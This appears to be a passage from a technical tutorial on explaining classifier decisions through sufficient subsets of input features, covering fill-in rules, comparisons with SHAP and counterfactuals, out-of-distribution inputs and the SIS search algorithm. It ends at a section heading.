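# Finding and testing the smallest part of an input that accounts for a classifier's decision

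## What a sufficient subset is

A classifier is a program that sorts inputs into categories, such as loan applications into "grant" and "refuse", film reviews into positive and negative, or images by the object they show. Many classifiers are neural networks, which learn to sort from examples and usually involve far too much arithmetic for anyone to read. An input's features are the units that can be kept or withheld, such as the columns of a table, the words of a review, or the pixels of an image. The classifier computes a number, called the score, from the features and outputs "yes" for a category when the score reaches a set threshold.

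A sufficient subset is one way to explain a single decision. It is a set of features that, held at their actual values, keeps the decision the same when the other features' values are replaced. If a review classifier still outputs "positive" after every word except "superb" is removed, then "superb" is a sufficient subset of that review. *What made you do this?* (Carter, Mueller and colleagues, 2019) formulates the idea for any scoring model. Let f be the score, x the input, τ the threshold, and x_S the input with all information outside the set S removed. The task is to find the smallest S for which f(x_S) ≥ τ. Logicians were working on nearly the same object at about the same time, and their names for it ("abductive explanation", "sufficient reason") are still common.

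Most classifiers cannot run with part of the input missing, so "removed" features have to be replaced with other values. The features outside the subset are called the withheld features, and the rule that supplies their values is the fill-in rule. Bassan, Eliav and Gur (2025), in *Explain Yourself, Briefly!*, sort the options into three: one fixed set of neutral values, random draws, or every value within some range. They also point out that the complete input is sufficient for any model. Sufficiency alone therefore explains nothing, and the aim is to find how small a sufficient subset can be.

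### A classifier with four features

A toy classifier shows most of what matters. It has four features, and all four equal 1 in the input to be explained. Their weights are 4, 3, 1 and 0, and the bias (a constant added to every score) is −3:

score = 4x₁ + 3x₂ + 1x₃ + 0x₄ − 3

The classifier outputs "yes" when the score is at least 0.5. The full input scores 5, so the decision is "yes". With 0 standing in for every withheld feature, the subsets come out like this:

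| Features kept | Score | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3, 4 | 5 | yes |
| 2, 3, 4 | 1 | yes |
| 2, 3 | 1 | yes |
| 1 | 1 | yes |
| 2 | 0 | no |
| 3 | −2 | no |
| none | −3 | no |

Feature 1 alone is enough. Features 2 and 3 are enough together, but neither is enough without the other. In the last row, every feature is withheld and the output is "no", which makes "no" the default and means that a "yes" needs an explanation. If the classifier reaches a decision even on an average input, the method of Carter and colleagues returns no subset, because no particular feature is responsible for the decision.

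The set {2, 3} is subset-minimal, meaning that it is sufficient and no smaller set inside it is. Testing the removal of each feature separately is not enough to establish this, because a model can lose its "yes" when one word is removed and regain it when a second is removed too. A sufficient subset is smallest if no other sufficient subset of the input has fewer features. The set {2, 3} is not smallest, because {1} is also sufficient and has fewer features. Every smallest sufficient subset is subset-minimal, but a subset-minimal one may not be smallest. *Unifying Formal Explanations* (Bassan, Huang and Katz, 2026) illustrates this with the rule "x₁, or both x₂ and x₃", which matches the toy classifier when its features can only be 0 or 1.

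The choice between a smallest subset and a subset-minimal one depends partly on computation, since finding a smallest subset is far harder in general, and partly on the use. *On Explaining Proxy Discrimination and Unfairness in Individual Decisions* (2025), which looks for hidden discrimination in single decisions, uses subset-minimal sets, although the result varies with the order in which the algorithm considers the features. In the toy example, one order yields {1} and another yields {2, 3}, so an auditor who saw only {1} would not learn that the values of features 2 and 3 are also sufficient for a "yes".

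### Importance scores and counterfactuals

The more familiar way to explain a decision is to score each feature's importance. SHAP, the best-known tool for this, uses the Shapley value from game theory, which is the change in the model's average output when a feature is added, averaged over all the orders in which the features could be added one at a time. If 0 again stands in for the missing features, the toy's four features score 4, 3, 1 and 0, which add up to the output's rise from −3 to 5. These scores are correct, but they don't show which subsets are sufficient. For example, feature 2 scores three times as high as feature 3, but neither can produce a "yes" without the other.

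Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2026), in *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution*, argue that the problem is more fundamental. In their smallest example, a model has two features, each 0 or 1. When the first is 1, the output is 1 whatever the second is. When the first is 0, the output is −1/2 if the second is 0 and 3/2 if it is 1. For the input (1, 1), the first feature alone therefore guarantees the output. If all inputs are equally likely, the expected output is 3/4 with neither feature known, 1 with only the first known, 5/4 with only the second known, and 1 with both known. A feature's importance is the average change it makes over the two orders in which the features can be added. The first feature adds 1/4 if added first and subtracts 1/4 if added second, so its importance is 0. The second adds 1/2 if added first and nothing if added second, so its importance is 1/4.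 The second feature gets all the importance even though it cannot change the output when the first is 1.

Whether that is a flaw in SHAP depends on what it is used for. SHAP divides a change in the average output among the features, and the second feature does shift the average for someone who doesn't yet know the first. For someone asking which features were enough, SHAP ranks them in the wrong order. Létoffé and colleagues propose keeping the Shapley averaging but applying it to a different quantity, which is 1 if a set of features is sufficient and 0 if it is not. For the toy example with 0/1 features, this gives 2/3, 1/6, 1/6 and 0, so features 2 and 3 now tie, as they should. In their experiments, the new ranking of the top features often matched SHAP's on a small decision tree for iris flowers (an average overlap of 0.84, where 1 is a perfect match) and almost never on a network reading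 handwritten digits (0.00). These results show that the choice of quantity matters in practice, but not which ranking is right, since that depends on the question being asked.

*Binary Spiking Neural Networks as Causal Models* (2026) reports a plainer failure, in which SHAP marked some inputs as relevant although all their connections to the network had weight zero. The toy's fourth feature also has weight zero, and the exact calculation gives it a score of zero, so such errors presumably come from estimating the scores on a sample of inputs. A subset-minimal set cannot contain such a feature, because the set would still be sufficient without it.

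A counterfactual explanation instead describes a change that would reverse the decision. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, give the example of an applicant who is refused a loan on an income of £30,000 but would have got it on £45,000. They want to provide the smallest such change or a choice of several small ones, since the applicant may be unable to make the smallest. Vidal and Ferry (2026), in *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization*, compare the two kinds of explanation by asking which minimal changes would yield a different prediction and which minimal facts guarantee the same one.

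In the toy example, setting feature 1 to 0 does not reverse the decision, because features 2 and 3 still bring the score to 1. Feature 1 has to change together with feature 2 or feature 3. The minimal sets that can flip the decision are therefore {1, 2} and {1, 3}, while the minimal sufficient subsets are {1} and {2, 3}. Each flipping set must share a feature with each sufficient subset. Otherwise, changing the flipping set could reverse the decision while leaving the subset untouched, and the subset would not be sufficient. (This assumes that a sufficient subset must guarantee the decision for every value the other features can take.) Given all the minimal sets of one kind, one can work out all those of the other. An applicant who wants to know what to change needs the flipping sets, while someone checking whether the bank had proper grounds needs the sufficient subsets.

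### Faithful and plausible

An explanation can persuade people without being accurate. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) asks researchers to distinguish plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation is to people, from faithfulness, which is how accurately it reflects the model's reasoning. If the toy's fourth feature stood for something that any loan officer would expect to count, an explanation naming it would be plausible but completely unfaithful. Jacovi and Goldberg give the example of a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation, and takes the explanation for the model's actual reasoning. They think a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case in that situation.

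By their argument, asking people to rate explanations does not test faithfulness, because people who could tell whether an explanation matched the model would not have needed the explanation. Measuring whether explanations improve users' performance does not test it either. Their example is a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would soon perform better because they would learn when to trust the model, even though every highlight would be unfaithful. Nobody has since found a direct measure. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) still describes faithfulness as an open problem that researchers approach through proxies, each with its own assumptions.

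Sufficient subsets have an advantage here because one can check them by running the model, but the guarantee they give is narrow. According to *MiSS* (2026), a method for classifiers of three-dimensional point clouds, the guarantee is relative to the given input, how it is divided into parts, how the parts outside the subset are disturbed, and the threshold. In the toy example, {1} passes the test perfectly but omits features 2 and 3, which supplied four of the eight points that raised the score from −3 to 5. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that researchers should treat faithfulness as a matter of degree, and {1} is a good example of why, since it correctly identifies what was enough for the decision but not everything the model used.

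### Adversarial attacks

An adversarial attack is a search for input changes, usually small ones, that alter the model's decision. The US standards agency NIST (2025) maintains a taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, where this kind is called evasion. SecurityWeek reports that one of NIST's examples is an attacker creating confusing lane markings for autonomous vehicles. The best attack on the toy classifier lowers features 1, 2 and 3 together. If each may move by at most ε, the score can fall by 8ε, so the decision stays "yes" unless ε exceeds 0.5625. The same search, run over only the withheld features, can be used to try to refute a sufficient subset. If feature 1 is held at 1 and the others can take any value between 0 and 1, the lowest score an attacker can reach is 1, which is still a "yes".

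### The information bottleneck

Keeping little of the input while still accounting for the output is a trade-off, and information theory has a general formula for it. Its basic quantity is mutual information: how much learning one thing reduces one's uncertainty about another, measured in bits, where one bit is the answer to a fair yes/no question. It is zero when the two things are unrelated. Tishby, Pereira and Bialek (1999), in *The information bottleneck method*, consider a signal X, a compressed version T and some other quantity Y that one cares about. A good T makes I(X;T), its information about the signal, small while keeping I(T;Y), its information about the quantity of interest, large. They combine the two by minimising

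I(X;T) − β·I(T;Y)

where β sets the price. At β = 0 the best T is a single point that keeps nothing, and as β grows T becomes as detailed as one likes. Their example is speech, where a transcript carries far less information than the sound wave and loses none of the words. What counts as relevant depends entirely on Y. If Y were the identity of the speaker, the transcript would be a poor choice.

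For the toy, let every combination of 0s and 1s be equally likely, let Y be the decision, and let T be a copy of some of the features:

| T keeps | I(X;T), bits | I(T;Y), bits |
|---|---|---|
| nothing | 0 | 0 |
| feature 1 | 1 | 0.55 |
| features 1, 2 | 2 | 0.70 |
| features 1, 2, 3 | 3 | 0.95 |
| all four | 4 | 0.95 |

Among these choices, the formula favours keeping nothing when β is below about 1.8, feature 1 alone when β is between about 1.8 and 4.9, and features 1, 2 and 3 above that. Keeping features 1 and 2 without 3 is never the best choice. Feature 4 adds one bit to I(X;T) but no information about the decision, so no value of β favours including it. *The deterministic information bottleneck* (2016) penalises the entropy of T (the total information in it) instead of I(X;T), and the two are equal when T copies features.

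The table averages over all inputs, whereas a sufficient subset is specific to one input. In *Explaining A Black-box By Using A Deep Variational Information Bottleneck Approach*, Bang, Xie and colleagues (2021) let the choice of features vary from input to input, with Y as the output of the model being explained. They attach β to the other term, so a larger β means a shorter explanation. They also give a reason for measuring information and not just counting words. "Great, great" and "great, thought-provoking" are both two words long, but the first repeats itself, and they argue that the information term steers the method towards the second.

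### Who needs sufficient subsets

Courts and lenders already rely on models to screen people, and an auditor can examine the subset behind a refusal to judge whether those facts were proper grounds for it, or whether one of them is a stand-in for race or sex. Developers use subsets to find out why a model went wrong. Bang and colleagues explained why a sentiment classifier had taken a negative review of a gangster film for a positive one, tracing the error to positive words such as "enjoyable" and "exciting". Those words are a misleading summary of the review, but they show a developer what caused the mistake.

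Scientists instead want to learn something from a model that predicts well. Carter and colleagues applied their method to networks trained on DNA, text and images, and grouped the subsets from many inputs to see which patterns a network relies on in general. It is easiest to read too much into the result when using it this way, because a sufficient subset shows what the model responds to, and the model may have learned something false, or something true only of its training data. Wachter and colleagues make the same point about counterfactuals, which they say describe only what the decision-maker believes. Their example is someone who considers a person more trustworthy for being a Capricorn. If a classifier had learned the same rule, the star sign would be a sufficient subset.

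## Choosing what fills the withheld features

A practitioner first chooses a rule for filling in the withheld features. The same subset can be sufficient under one rule and insufficient under another, even when the model and input stay the same.

### Three definitions

Let x be the input, f(x) the model's decision, and S a set of features. Write (x_S; z) for the input that takes the features in S from x and all the others from a second input z. The three kinds of sufficiency differ in which z they cover. Bassan and colleagues, in *Explain Yourself, Briefly!*, define them roughly like this:

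- Baseline sufficiency: f(x_S; z) = f(x) for one fixed z, such as an all-black image.
- Sampled sufficiency: f(x_S; z) = f(x) with probability at least p, when one draws z at random from a stated distribution, given that z agrees with x on S.
- Worst-case sufficiency: f(x_S; z) = f(x) for every z within a distance ε of x. Usually this means that each withheld feature may move by up to ε.

(The literature calls the second kind "probabilistic" and the third "robust".)

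The table gives results for six subsets of the toy classifier's features. The classifier computes the score 4x₁ + 3x₂ + 1x₃ + 0x₄ − 3 and outputs "yes" when the score is at least 0.5. Every feature of the input equals 1. For sampled sufficiency, each withheld feature is set to 0 or 1 with equal probability.

| Features kept | Score with 0 as the fill | Share of "yes" with random fills | Lowest score, moves up to 1 | Lowest score, moves up to 2 |
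|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | −3 | 62.5% | −3 | −11 |
| 1 | 1 | 100% | 1 | −3 |
| 2 | 0 | 75% | 0 | −5 |
| 3 | −2 | 75% | −2 | −9 |
| 2, 3 | 1 | 100% | 1 | −3 |
| 1, 2 | 4 | 100% | 4 | 3 |

With zeros as the fill, {1} passes and {2} fails, as before. With random fills, {2} loses the "yes" only if features 1 and 3 both come up 0, which happens a quarter of the time. Whether 75% is good enough depends on p. At p = 0.7, feature 2 alone is sufficient, and at p = 0.6 so is the empty set, because this classifier outputs "yes" for most inputs anyway. When withheld features may move by up to 1, {1} and {2, 3} both pass. When they may move by up to 2, both fail, and the smallest subset that passes is {1, 2}. (The zero column matches the column for moves up to 1 only because no weight is negative, which makes the lowest allowed value the worst one.)

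Baseline sufficiency takes the least computation to check, since it needs only one run of the model. It also suits models that have a value meaning "missing". In the early training of BERT, a language model from 2018, a special mask token stood in for hidden words, so that token is a natural fill. Pixels and table columns rarely have such a value, and without one the result depends on an arbitrary fill. Hsieh, Yeh and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluations and Methods for Explanation through Robustness Analysis*, point out that a fixed fill favours features whose values are far from it. If black stands for "removed", then removing a black dog barely changes the image, and the explanation tends to leave the dog out. In the extreme case, if the fill in the toy example were 1 instead of 0, withholding a feature would change nothing and the empty set would pass.

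The main argument for sampling is that worst-case sufficiency can be too rigid for practical use. *On Computing Probabilistic Explanations for Decision Trees* (Arenas, Barceló and colleagues, 2022) makes this argument, noting that a single odd combination of withheld values is enough to disqualify a subset. Under sampling, the person receiving the explanation sets the probability threshold p and so decides how many exceptions to tolerate. One can estimate the probability by running the model a finite number of times, without looking inside it. The drawback is that a subset that holds 95% of the time gives no information about the other 5%.

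Those exceptions may be what matters in a safety-critical system, and Bassan and colleagues see worst-case sufficiency as useful there. But for a neural network, checking even one subset of features against every value the withheld features can take within a range is computationally hard, and over a wide range the subsets can grow to include most of the input.

### Adding features to a sufficient subset

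Under worst-case sufficiency, a sufficient subset stays sufficient when more features of the true input are added to it. Fixing another feature at its actual value can only rule out possible inputs, not add new ones. If none of the original possible inputs changed the decision, none of the remaining ones will.

The other two kinds have no such guarantee. Take a second toy with three features, all equal to 1, and the same threshold of 0.5:

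score = 2x₁ − 3x₂ + 3x₃ − 1

The full input scores 1, a "yes". When the withheld features are filled with zeros, feature 1 alone also scores 1, so it suffices. Adding feature 2 lowers the score to −2, a "no", and then adding feature 3 restores the "yes". Feature 2 counts against the decision, but filling it with zero removes its effect. With random fills of 0 and 1, adding feature 2 to feature 1 also makes the "yes" less likely, reducing its probability from 75% to 50%. If the withheld features can take any value between 0 and 1, feature 1 alone no longer suffices, because the decision changes to "no" when feature 2 is 1 and feature 3 is 0. The smallest subset that suffices under this test is {1, 3}, and it still suffices when feature 2 is added.

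This happens in real classifiers. In *Probabilistic Stability Guarantees for Feature Attributions*, Jin, Xue and colleagues (2025) give an example in which LIME, a popular explanation tool, picked out patches of a loggerhead turtle photograph that kept the model's decision with everything else set to zero. Adding three more patches of the same photograph changed the output to "coral reef". They propose adding up to r random features to the subset and measuring how often the decision holds. About 150 random additions are enough to estimate that rate to within ten percentage points at 90% confidence. According to *Stability Guarantees for Feature Attributions with Multiplicative Smoothing* (2023), a model whose decision never changed this way would have to respond to added features in a nearly one-directional way, which is especially difficult to achieve with neural networks.

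Under worst-case sufficiency, testing the removal of each feature separately is enough to show that a subset is subset-minimal, though in general it is not. If a much smaller set inside the subset were sufficient, one could add features back to it until only one was missing, and the result would also be sufficient. This argument does not hold under the other two definitions.

Arenas and colleagues give an example with three features, each 0 or 1, and a decision tree that outputs "yes" unless exactly two of them are 1. The input is (1, 1, 1), withheld features are filled at random, and the probability of "yes" must be at least p = 5/8. If any one feature is withheld, it is filled with 0 half the time, which changes the output to "no", so the remaining two features are not sufficient. If all three are withheld, five of the eight possible inputs give "yes", which meets the threshold. A search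 that removes one feature at a time would stop at the full input and report that every feature is needed, when none is. They also prove that, unless P = NP, no fast algorithm finds subset-minimal sets for decision trees in general when the fills are sampled, although a very simple one does so under worst-case sufficiency.

*MiSS*, the method for point clouds, assumes that adding parts never hurts. The paper acknowledges that without this assumption, its check establishes only that no single part can be removed. *Unifying Formal Explanations*, by Bassan and colleagues, proves that this difficulty disappears if one instead measures, on average, how often two random inputs that agree on S get the same decision. For the tree above, this average is 53% when S is empty and rises to 56%, 62.5% and 100% as features are added. For any model, adding features never lowers the average, so removing them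 one at a time ends at a subset-minimal set. But that set describes the model in general, whereas a refused loan applicant wants an explanation of one decision.

### The same subsets under three tests

An experiment in *Explain Yourself, Briefly!* shows how much the choice matters in practice. Bassan and colleagues used existing methods to find subsets of pixels for the decisions of a small network that reads handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset, then scored the same subsets under all three definitions. SIS is the method of Carter and colleagues, Anchors is a widely used tool that looks for subsets with high sampled sufficiency, and gradient search adjusts a mask in small steps. Each score is the percentage of test images on which the subset kept the decision.

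| Method | Pixels kept | Worst-case | Sampled | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anchors | 9.0% | 97.5% | 91.1% | 16.1% |
| SIS | 2.4% | 98.1% | 90.7% | 46.1% |
| Gradient search | 40.4% | 97.6% | 94.1% | 16.7% |

All three methods look nearly perfect in the worst-case column, but none of them appears to work in the last column.

The worst-case test was the easiest to pass because it let each withheld pixel move by at most 0.12, where 1 is the distance from black to white. A white pixel in the stroke of a "7" could darken only to 0.88, so the whole digit stayed visible, including the parts that the test was supposed to withhold. The baseline test painted the withheld pixels black, which moves a white pixel by 1, more than eight times as far. Black fill is therefore outside the range that the worst-case test covers, and passing one test does not imply passing the other. The first toy's score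 likewise cannot fall below 4.04 if every feature may move by at most 0.12, so the empty set passes.

A worst-case score over a small range partly measures how well the classifier resists small changes, whichever pixels one keeps. Comparing it with the score for an empty subset would show how much of the 97.5% was due to the chosen pixels. Bassan and colleagues chose 0.12 as a compromise, large enough to be a challenge but not so large that the images became unrecognisable.

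The sampled score is lower than the worst-case score, which should be impossible if both cover the same range, because a subset that withstands every value in a range also withstands random draws from it. Either the random draws went further than 0.12, or the attack missed some changes that the draws hit. The second is quite possible, because the worst-case scores come from a ten-step attack, which can miss changes that would alter the decision. The 97.5% is therefore best read as an upper limit.

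A small range leaves out fills that would change the decision, and fewer subsets pass when it is widened. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, the same researchers trained networks to output their own sufficient subsets. When they trained and tested with a range of 0.01, 99.3% of the subsets passed. At 0.12, 90.4% passed, and at 0.5, 68.1% did, even though the subsets had grown to about a third of the image and the classifier had lost 14 points of accuracy. Random fills showed a similar pattern. Fills drawn from within 0.12 of the true pixel gave subsets that covered 9.4% of the image and held 88% of the time, while fills drawn from the whole range of pixel values gave subsets that covered 51% and held only 16% of the time.

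A fixed fill is not always the harder test. On film reviews, the subsets that these self-explaining networks chose averaged 29% of the words when mask tokens filled the gaps and 50% when random words did. In one negative review, "don't" and "off" were among the few words the network needed when the rest were masked. When the rest were random words, which might happen to be favourable, it needed longer phrases such as "wandering off the tv". On a second task, judging whether one sentence follows from another, subsets trained against random words passed the mask-token test 93% of the time, but subsets trained against mask tokens passed the random-word test only 45% of the time. Bassan and colleagues suggest that the black background was so hard because a digit with most of its strokes blacked out is a strange input for a network trained only on whole digits, whereas BERT's training included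 the mask token.

### Inputs the model has never seen

The main objection to this procedure is that nearly every test of a subset creates an out-of-distribution input, meaning one unlike those the model was trained on. *A Meaningful Perturbation Metric for Evaluating Explainability Methods* (2025) gives examples of image classifiers switching to unrelated classes after random pixels are deleted, blurred or replaced with the average colour.

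The opposite failure, in which the classifier keeps its decision on a strange input, is a greater concern for sufficient subsets. Chanchal, Kelly and Chockler (2025), in *Activation-Deactivation*, looked for the sufficient pixels in a photograph of an ibex, using four different fill values. The network classified all four results as an ibex, though none contained any part of the animal. The network may have learned to recognise ibexes by their surroundings, or the fill may have contributed to the classification, and we cannot determine which from this test. They found that no fill value was consistently best across three networks and three datasets.

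Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, try to say exactly what is wrong with using out-of-distribution inputs. They argue that for one particular trained model, there is no ambiguity about why the output changed, because replacing the features changed it. They are therefore unconvinced by the usual complaint that one cannot tell whether the cause was missing information or a strange input. By the same reasoning, a subset that keeps the decision under a given fill does so however strange the input looks.

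Hase and colleagues object that people expect an explanation to reflect what the model learned from its data. Suppose someone trains BERT to label single words as positive or negative, then explains each label by replacing the word with the mask token. Every explanation now depends on the model's output for a lone mask token. That token never appeared in the sentiment data, so the random starting weights and the training settings, rather than the data, largely determined the output. Hase and colleagues call such explanations "socially misaligned", meaning that they convey a different kind of information from the kind people expect. The subset may correctly describe how the program behaves and still mislead people about what it learned.

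### Remedies

The mildest remedy is to choose a fill that the model handles well. Hase and colleagues compared five ways to remove words, using BERT and a related model, RoBERTa, on two datasets. They removed 20%, 50% or 80% of the words at random and measured how far accuracy fell, assuming that it would fall less when the input was of a familiar kind. The two best methods were inserting the mask token and hiding the words from the model's attention mechanism. Replacing words with vectors of zeros was up to 10 points worse than the mask token. The most realistic method, which averages over words that a language model proposes for the gap, was regularly more than 10 points worse than the best one. Accuracy is an imperfect measure here, because a plausible replacement word can reverse the meaning of a review, and the model should then change its output.

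For images, a generative model can paint over the withheld region so that the result still looks like a real image. *Photorealistic Inpainting for Perturbation-based Explanations in Ecological Monitoring* (2025) applies this to wildlife monitoring, following medical studies that painted healthy tissue over tumours and lesions. Chanchal and colleagues object that this uses a second black box to explain the first, and Hsieh and colleagues object that the fill inherits the generator's biases.

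Under the definition of sampled sufficiency, a realistic fill can also make a feature count as sufficient when the model ignores it. Suppose that in the first toy's data feature 4 always equals feature 1. If only feature 4 is kept, a realistic fill must restore feature 1 to its true value, so the output is "yes" every time. Feature 4 then counts as sufficient, although its weight is zero. Similarly, a generator shown a dog's tail may paint the rest of the dog. The rule that a subset-minimal set never contains a feature the model ignores holds only when the fills don't depend on the features kept. *MiSS* replaces each withheld part of a point cloud with a random patch from a bank of realistic ones. This makes the fill less likely to restore the original object, but the assembled object may be one that never occurs.

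Hsieh and colleagues prefer to make small worst-case changes to the real input instead of removing features. This needs no generator or neutral value, and it keeps the input close to the kind the model was trained on. However, it also leaves most of the information in the withheld features intact, as the MNIST scores show.

Chanchal and colleagues change the network instead of the image. In an image network built from convolutions (filters that slide across the picture), each internal value depends on a known patch of the input. Their method follows the withheld region through the layers and sets the corresponding internal values to zero, so it needs no fill colour. When nothing is withheld, the altered network gives the same outputs as the original. When pasted onto 100 plain backgrounds, the resulting subsets usually kept the decision more often than subsets found with ordinary fills. When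 pasted into photographs of other objects, they kept it only about 20% of the time at the strictest setting. The method needs access to the network's internals, works only for convolutional networks so far, and leaks a little information where a filter straddles the border of the withheld region. A block of zeros inside the network is arguably also a kind of fill, and the later layers may never have received such input before.

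The most thorough remedy is to train the model on inputs with gaps, so that they are no longer out of distribution. Hase and colleagues added to every training batch a copy of each text with 50% to 95% of its words removed at random and the label unchanged. Across six datasets, this lowered accuracy on complete texts by 0.7 points on average. Accuracy on texts with missing words rose by up to 22.9 points, and the differences between fill-in rules almost disappeared.

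Retraining on inputs with gaps also made the subsets look worse. On the sentence-pair task, the best subsets that a random search found for ordinary models raised confidence in the decision about 1.5 points above its level on the full input. For the retrained models, the best subsets lowered it by about 15 points. Hase and colleagues conclude that high scores are easier to reach when the inputs are strange, because it is easier to find a subset that pushes the model's confidence to an extreme. The effect on this score was small on the other datasets, but it is still a good reason to distrust a very small subset from a model that wasn't trained on inputs with gaps.

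Bassan and colleagues object that training on random gaps leaves open which features to hide and how many, and so risks hiding the ones that matter. In the first toy example, a copy with features 1 and 2 withheld would still carry the label "yes", so the model would learn to output "yes" on almost no evidence. Hase and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot guarantee to remove the influence of the random starting weights. Retraining also doesn't help an auditor who has to explain a model that a bank is already using, because the retrained model is a different one and may decide on different grounds.

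## Searching by adding or removing features

Testing one subset is straightforward once the fill-in rule is chosen. Finding a small subset that passes is harder, because p features have 2^p subsets. The toy classifier's input has 16 subsets, and a 30-word review has more than a billion.

In *Unifying Formal Explanations*, Bassan and colleagues prove that, unless P = NP, no fast algorithm for neural networks or tree ensembles can guarantee finding a subset whose size is within any fixed factor of the smallest. This holds even when the fills come from a dataset with a single entry. Practical searches are therefore greedy, adding or removing whichever single feature looks best at each step. The two best known, SIS and Anchors, need only the model's outputs, so an outside auditor can use them.

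### Removing one feature at a time

SIS, short for Sufficient Input Subsets, is the search that Carter and colleagues proposed along with their definition. It works like this:

1. Withhold each remaining feature in turn and note the score. Remove the feature whose loss leaves the score highest, and repeat until no features are left.
2. Starting from nothing, put the features back in reverse order, beginning with the last one removed, until the score reaches the threshold. The features now in place form a sufficient subset.
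3. Withhold that subset for good. If the rest of the input still reaches the threshold, return to step 1 with the remaining features. Otherwise stop.

The first pass over the toy classifier, with 0 as the fill, goes as follows:

| Features left | Score without 1 | Without 2 | Without 3 | Without 4 | Removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3, 4 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 4 |
| 1, 2, 3 | 1 | 2 | 4 | | 3 |
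| 1, 2 | 0 | 1 | | | 2 |
| 1 | −3 | | | | 1 |

Feature 1 was removed last, so it is added back first. Its score alone is 1, above the threshold of 0.5, so the first subset is {1}. With feature 1 withheld, the other three features still score 1 together, so the search continues. The second pass removes feature 4, then 3, then 2. Adding back feature 2 gives a score of 0, and adding feature 3 raises it to 1, so the second subset is {2, 3}. Only feature 4 remains, and its score of −3 is below the threshold, so the search ends. Feature 4 is never in a subset because removing it doesn't lower the score, so it is always removed first.

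Carter and colleagues prove two guarantees. One is that dropping any single feature from a subset that SIS returns makes the score fall below the threshold. At some point in step 1, exactly that subset was left. The search then removed the feature whose loss lowered the score least, and the score fell below the threshold. Removing any other feature would have lowered the score at least as much.

As before, this doesn't guarantee that the subset is subset-minimal. SIS tests only the sets along one path, so it can miss a smaller sufficient set inside the one it returns. For a linear score, such as the one in the toy example, no sufficient subset is smaller than the first one SIS finds.

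The other guarantee is that the classifier no longer makes the decision once all the subsets found are withheld. A sufficient subset may still remain among the other features. In the second toy example from the previous section, the score is 2x₁ − 3x₂ + 3x₃ − 1. SIS returns {3}, which scores 2, and then stops because features 1 and 2 together score −2. Feature 1 alone is also sufficient, but SIS misses it because feature 2 is still present and lowers the score when SIS checks whether to continue.

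SIS also misses subsets that overlap with those it has already found. If a classifier needs any two of three features, there are three sufficient pairs, and SIS returns one of them. Carter and colleagues kept the subsets from overlapping so that the search would be feasible and the subsets few enough to read.

The first pass on the toy example took 4 + 3 + 2 + 1 = 10 runs of the model. A pass over p features takes p(p + 1)/2 runs, so the number of runs grows with the square of the number of features. A small CIFAR-10 photograph has 1,024 pixels and needs about 525,000 runs per subset. This is manageable because the runs within one round don't depend on each other, so the model can process them together.

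### Why remove instead of add

Starting with no features and adding the most helpful one each time would usually take fewer runs, since the search could stop as soon as it reached the threshold. But some features help only in combination.

Suppose a classifier awards three points if features 1 and 2 are both present and one point each for features 3, 4 and 5, and outputs "yes" at three points or more. If missing features are filled with zeros, adding feature 1 or feature 2 alone doesn't raise the score, so a search that adds features one at a time selects features 3, 4 and 5. A search that removes features starts at six points. Removing feature 1 or 2 would lower the score by three points, while removing any other feature lowers it by one, so this search removes features 3, 4 and 5 and finds the smaller subset {1, 2}. If the classifier had no feature 5, the search that adds features would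 select features 3 and 4, still need both 1 and 2, and end with the complete input.

Carter and colleagues prefer removal because it always tests a feature in the presence of the others that remain. But a feature can look dispensable only because a substitute for it is still there.

### SIS on reviews, DNA and digits

In their 2019 experiments, Carter and colleagues trained networks to predict the scores that beer reviewers had given for aroma, appearance and palate, on a scale from 0 to 1. They counted a prediction of at least 0.85 as strongly positive and one of at most 0.45 as strongly negative, and looked for the words sufficient for each. They then compared SIS with three other ways of ordering the words, using the same rebuilding step for all four. The results for aroma were:

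| How the method orders the words | Median share of the review kept | Largest share kept |
|---|---|---|
| SIS | 3.9% | 17.3% |
| By the effect of withholding each word once | 5.1% | 18.3% |
| By LIME scores | 7.2% | 84.0% |
| By integrated gradients | 7.7% | 89.7% |

(Integrated gradients adds up how sensitive the score is to each word as the input changes gradually from a neutral one to the real one.)

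The second row is the most informative comparison because its method measures each word's effect only once, in the complete review, whereas SIS measures again after every removal. The drop from 5.1% to 3.9% is the gain from repeated measuring. However, SIS has a built-in advantage in this test because it orders words by the same score that determines whether a subset is sufficient.

For some reviews, people had marked the sentences that describe the aroma. On their own, these sentences often didn't preserve the network's prediction, which in one review fell from 0.93 for the full text to about 0.62. The more closely the marked sentences preserved the prediction, the more the SIS words tended to fall inside them (a correlation of 0.49). The disagreements between the SIS words and the marked sentences therefore seem to come at least partly from the network, which had learned to use words that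 people wouldn't choose.

DNA data allowed a better check, because biologists already knew much of the right answer. A transcription factor is a protein that attaches to DNA and helps control which genes are active. Each factor tends to bind to a short pattern of bases, called a motif. Carter and colleagues used 422 datasets, each with its own network trained to predict whether a factor binds to a sequence of 101 bases. They set the threshold for each dataset at the 90th percentile of the network's predictions, then compared the subsets with motifs from JASPAR, a public database. They measured the difference with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities match and grows the more they differ. SIS subsets were significantly closer to the known motifs than the subsets from any other method.

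This test assumes that a network that predicts binding well must have learned the motif. If a network relies on something else, a subset far from the motif could still explain it faithfully. But every method was applied to the same networks, so SIS's consistent lead across 422 datasets is still good evidence for it. Also, although SIS was not instructed to choose neighbouring bases, its subsets for the factor shown in detail fell into two groups of short sequences, each matching part of the motif.

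Carter and colleagues also used SIS to compare two networks that classify handwritten digits. Although their accuracy was similar (99.1% and 98.3%), the subsets found for one network were typically not sufficient for the other. For the digit 4, the convolutional network relied mainly on a few connected strokes, while the simpler network used pixels from all over the digit. They infer that the convolutional network would be more likely to mistake other characters with similar strokes for a 4.

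### Removing many pixels per step

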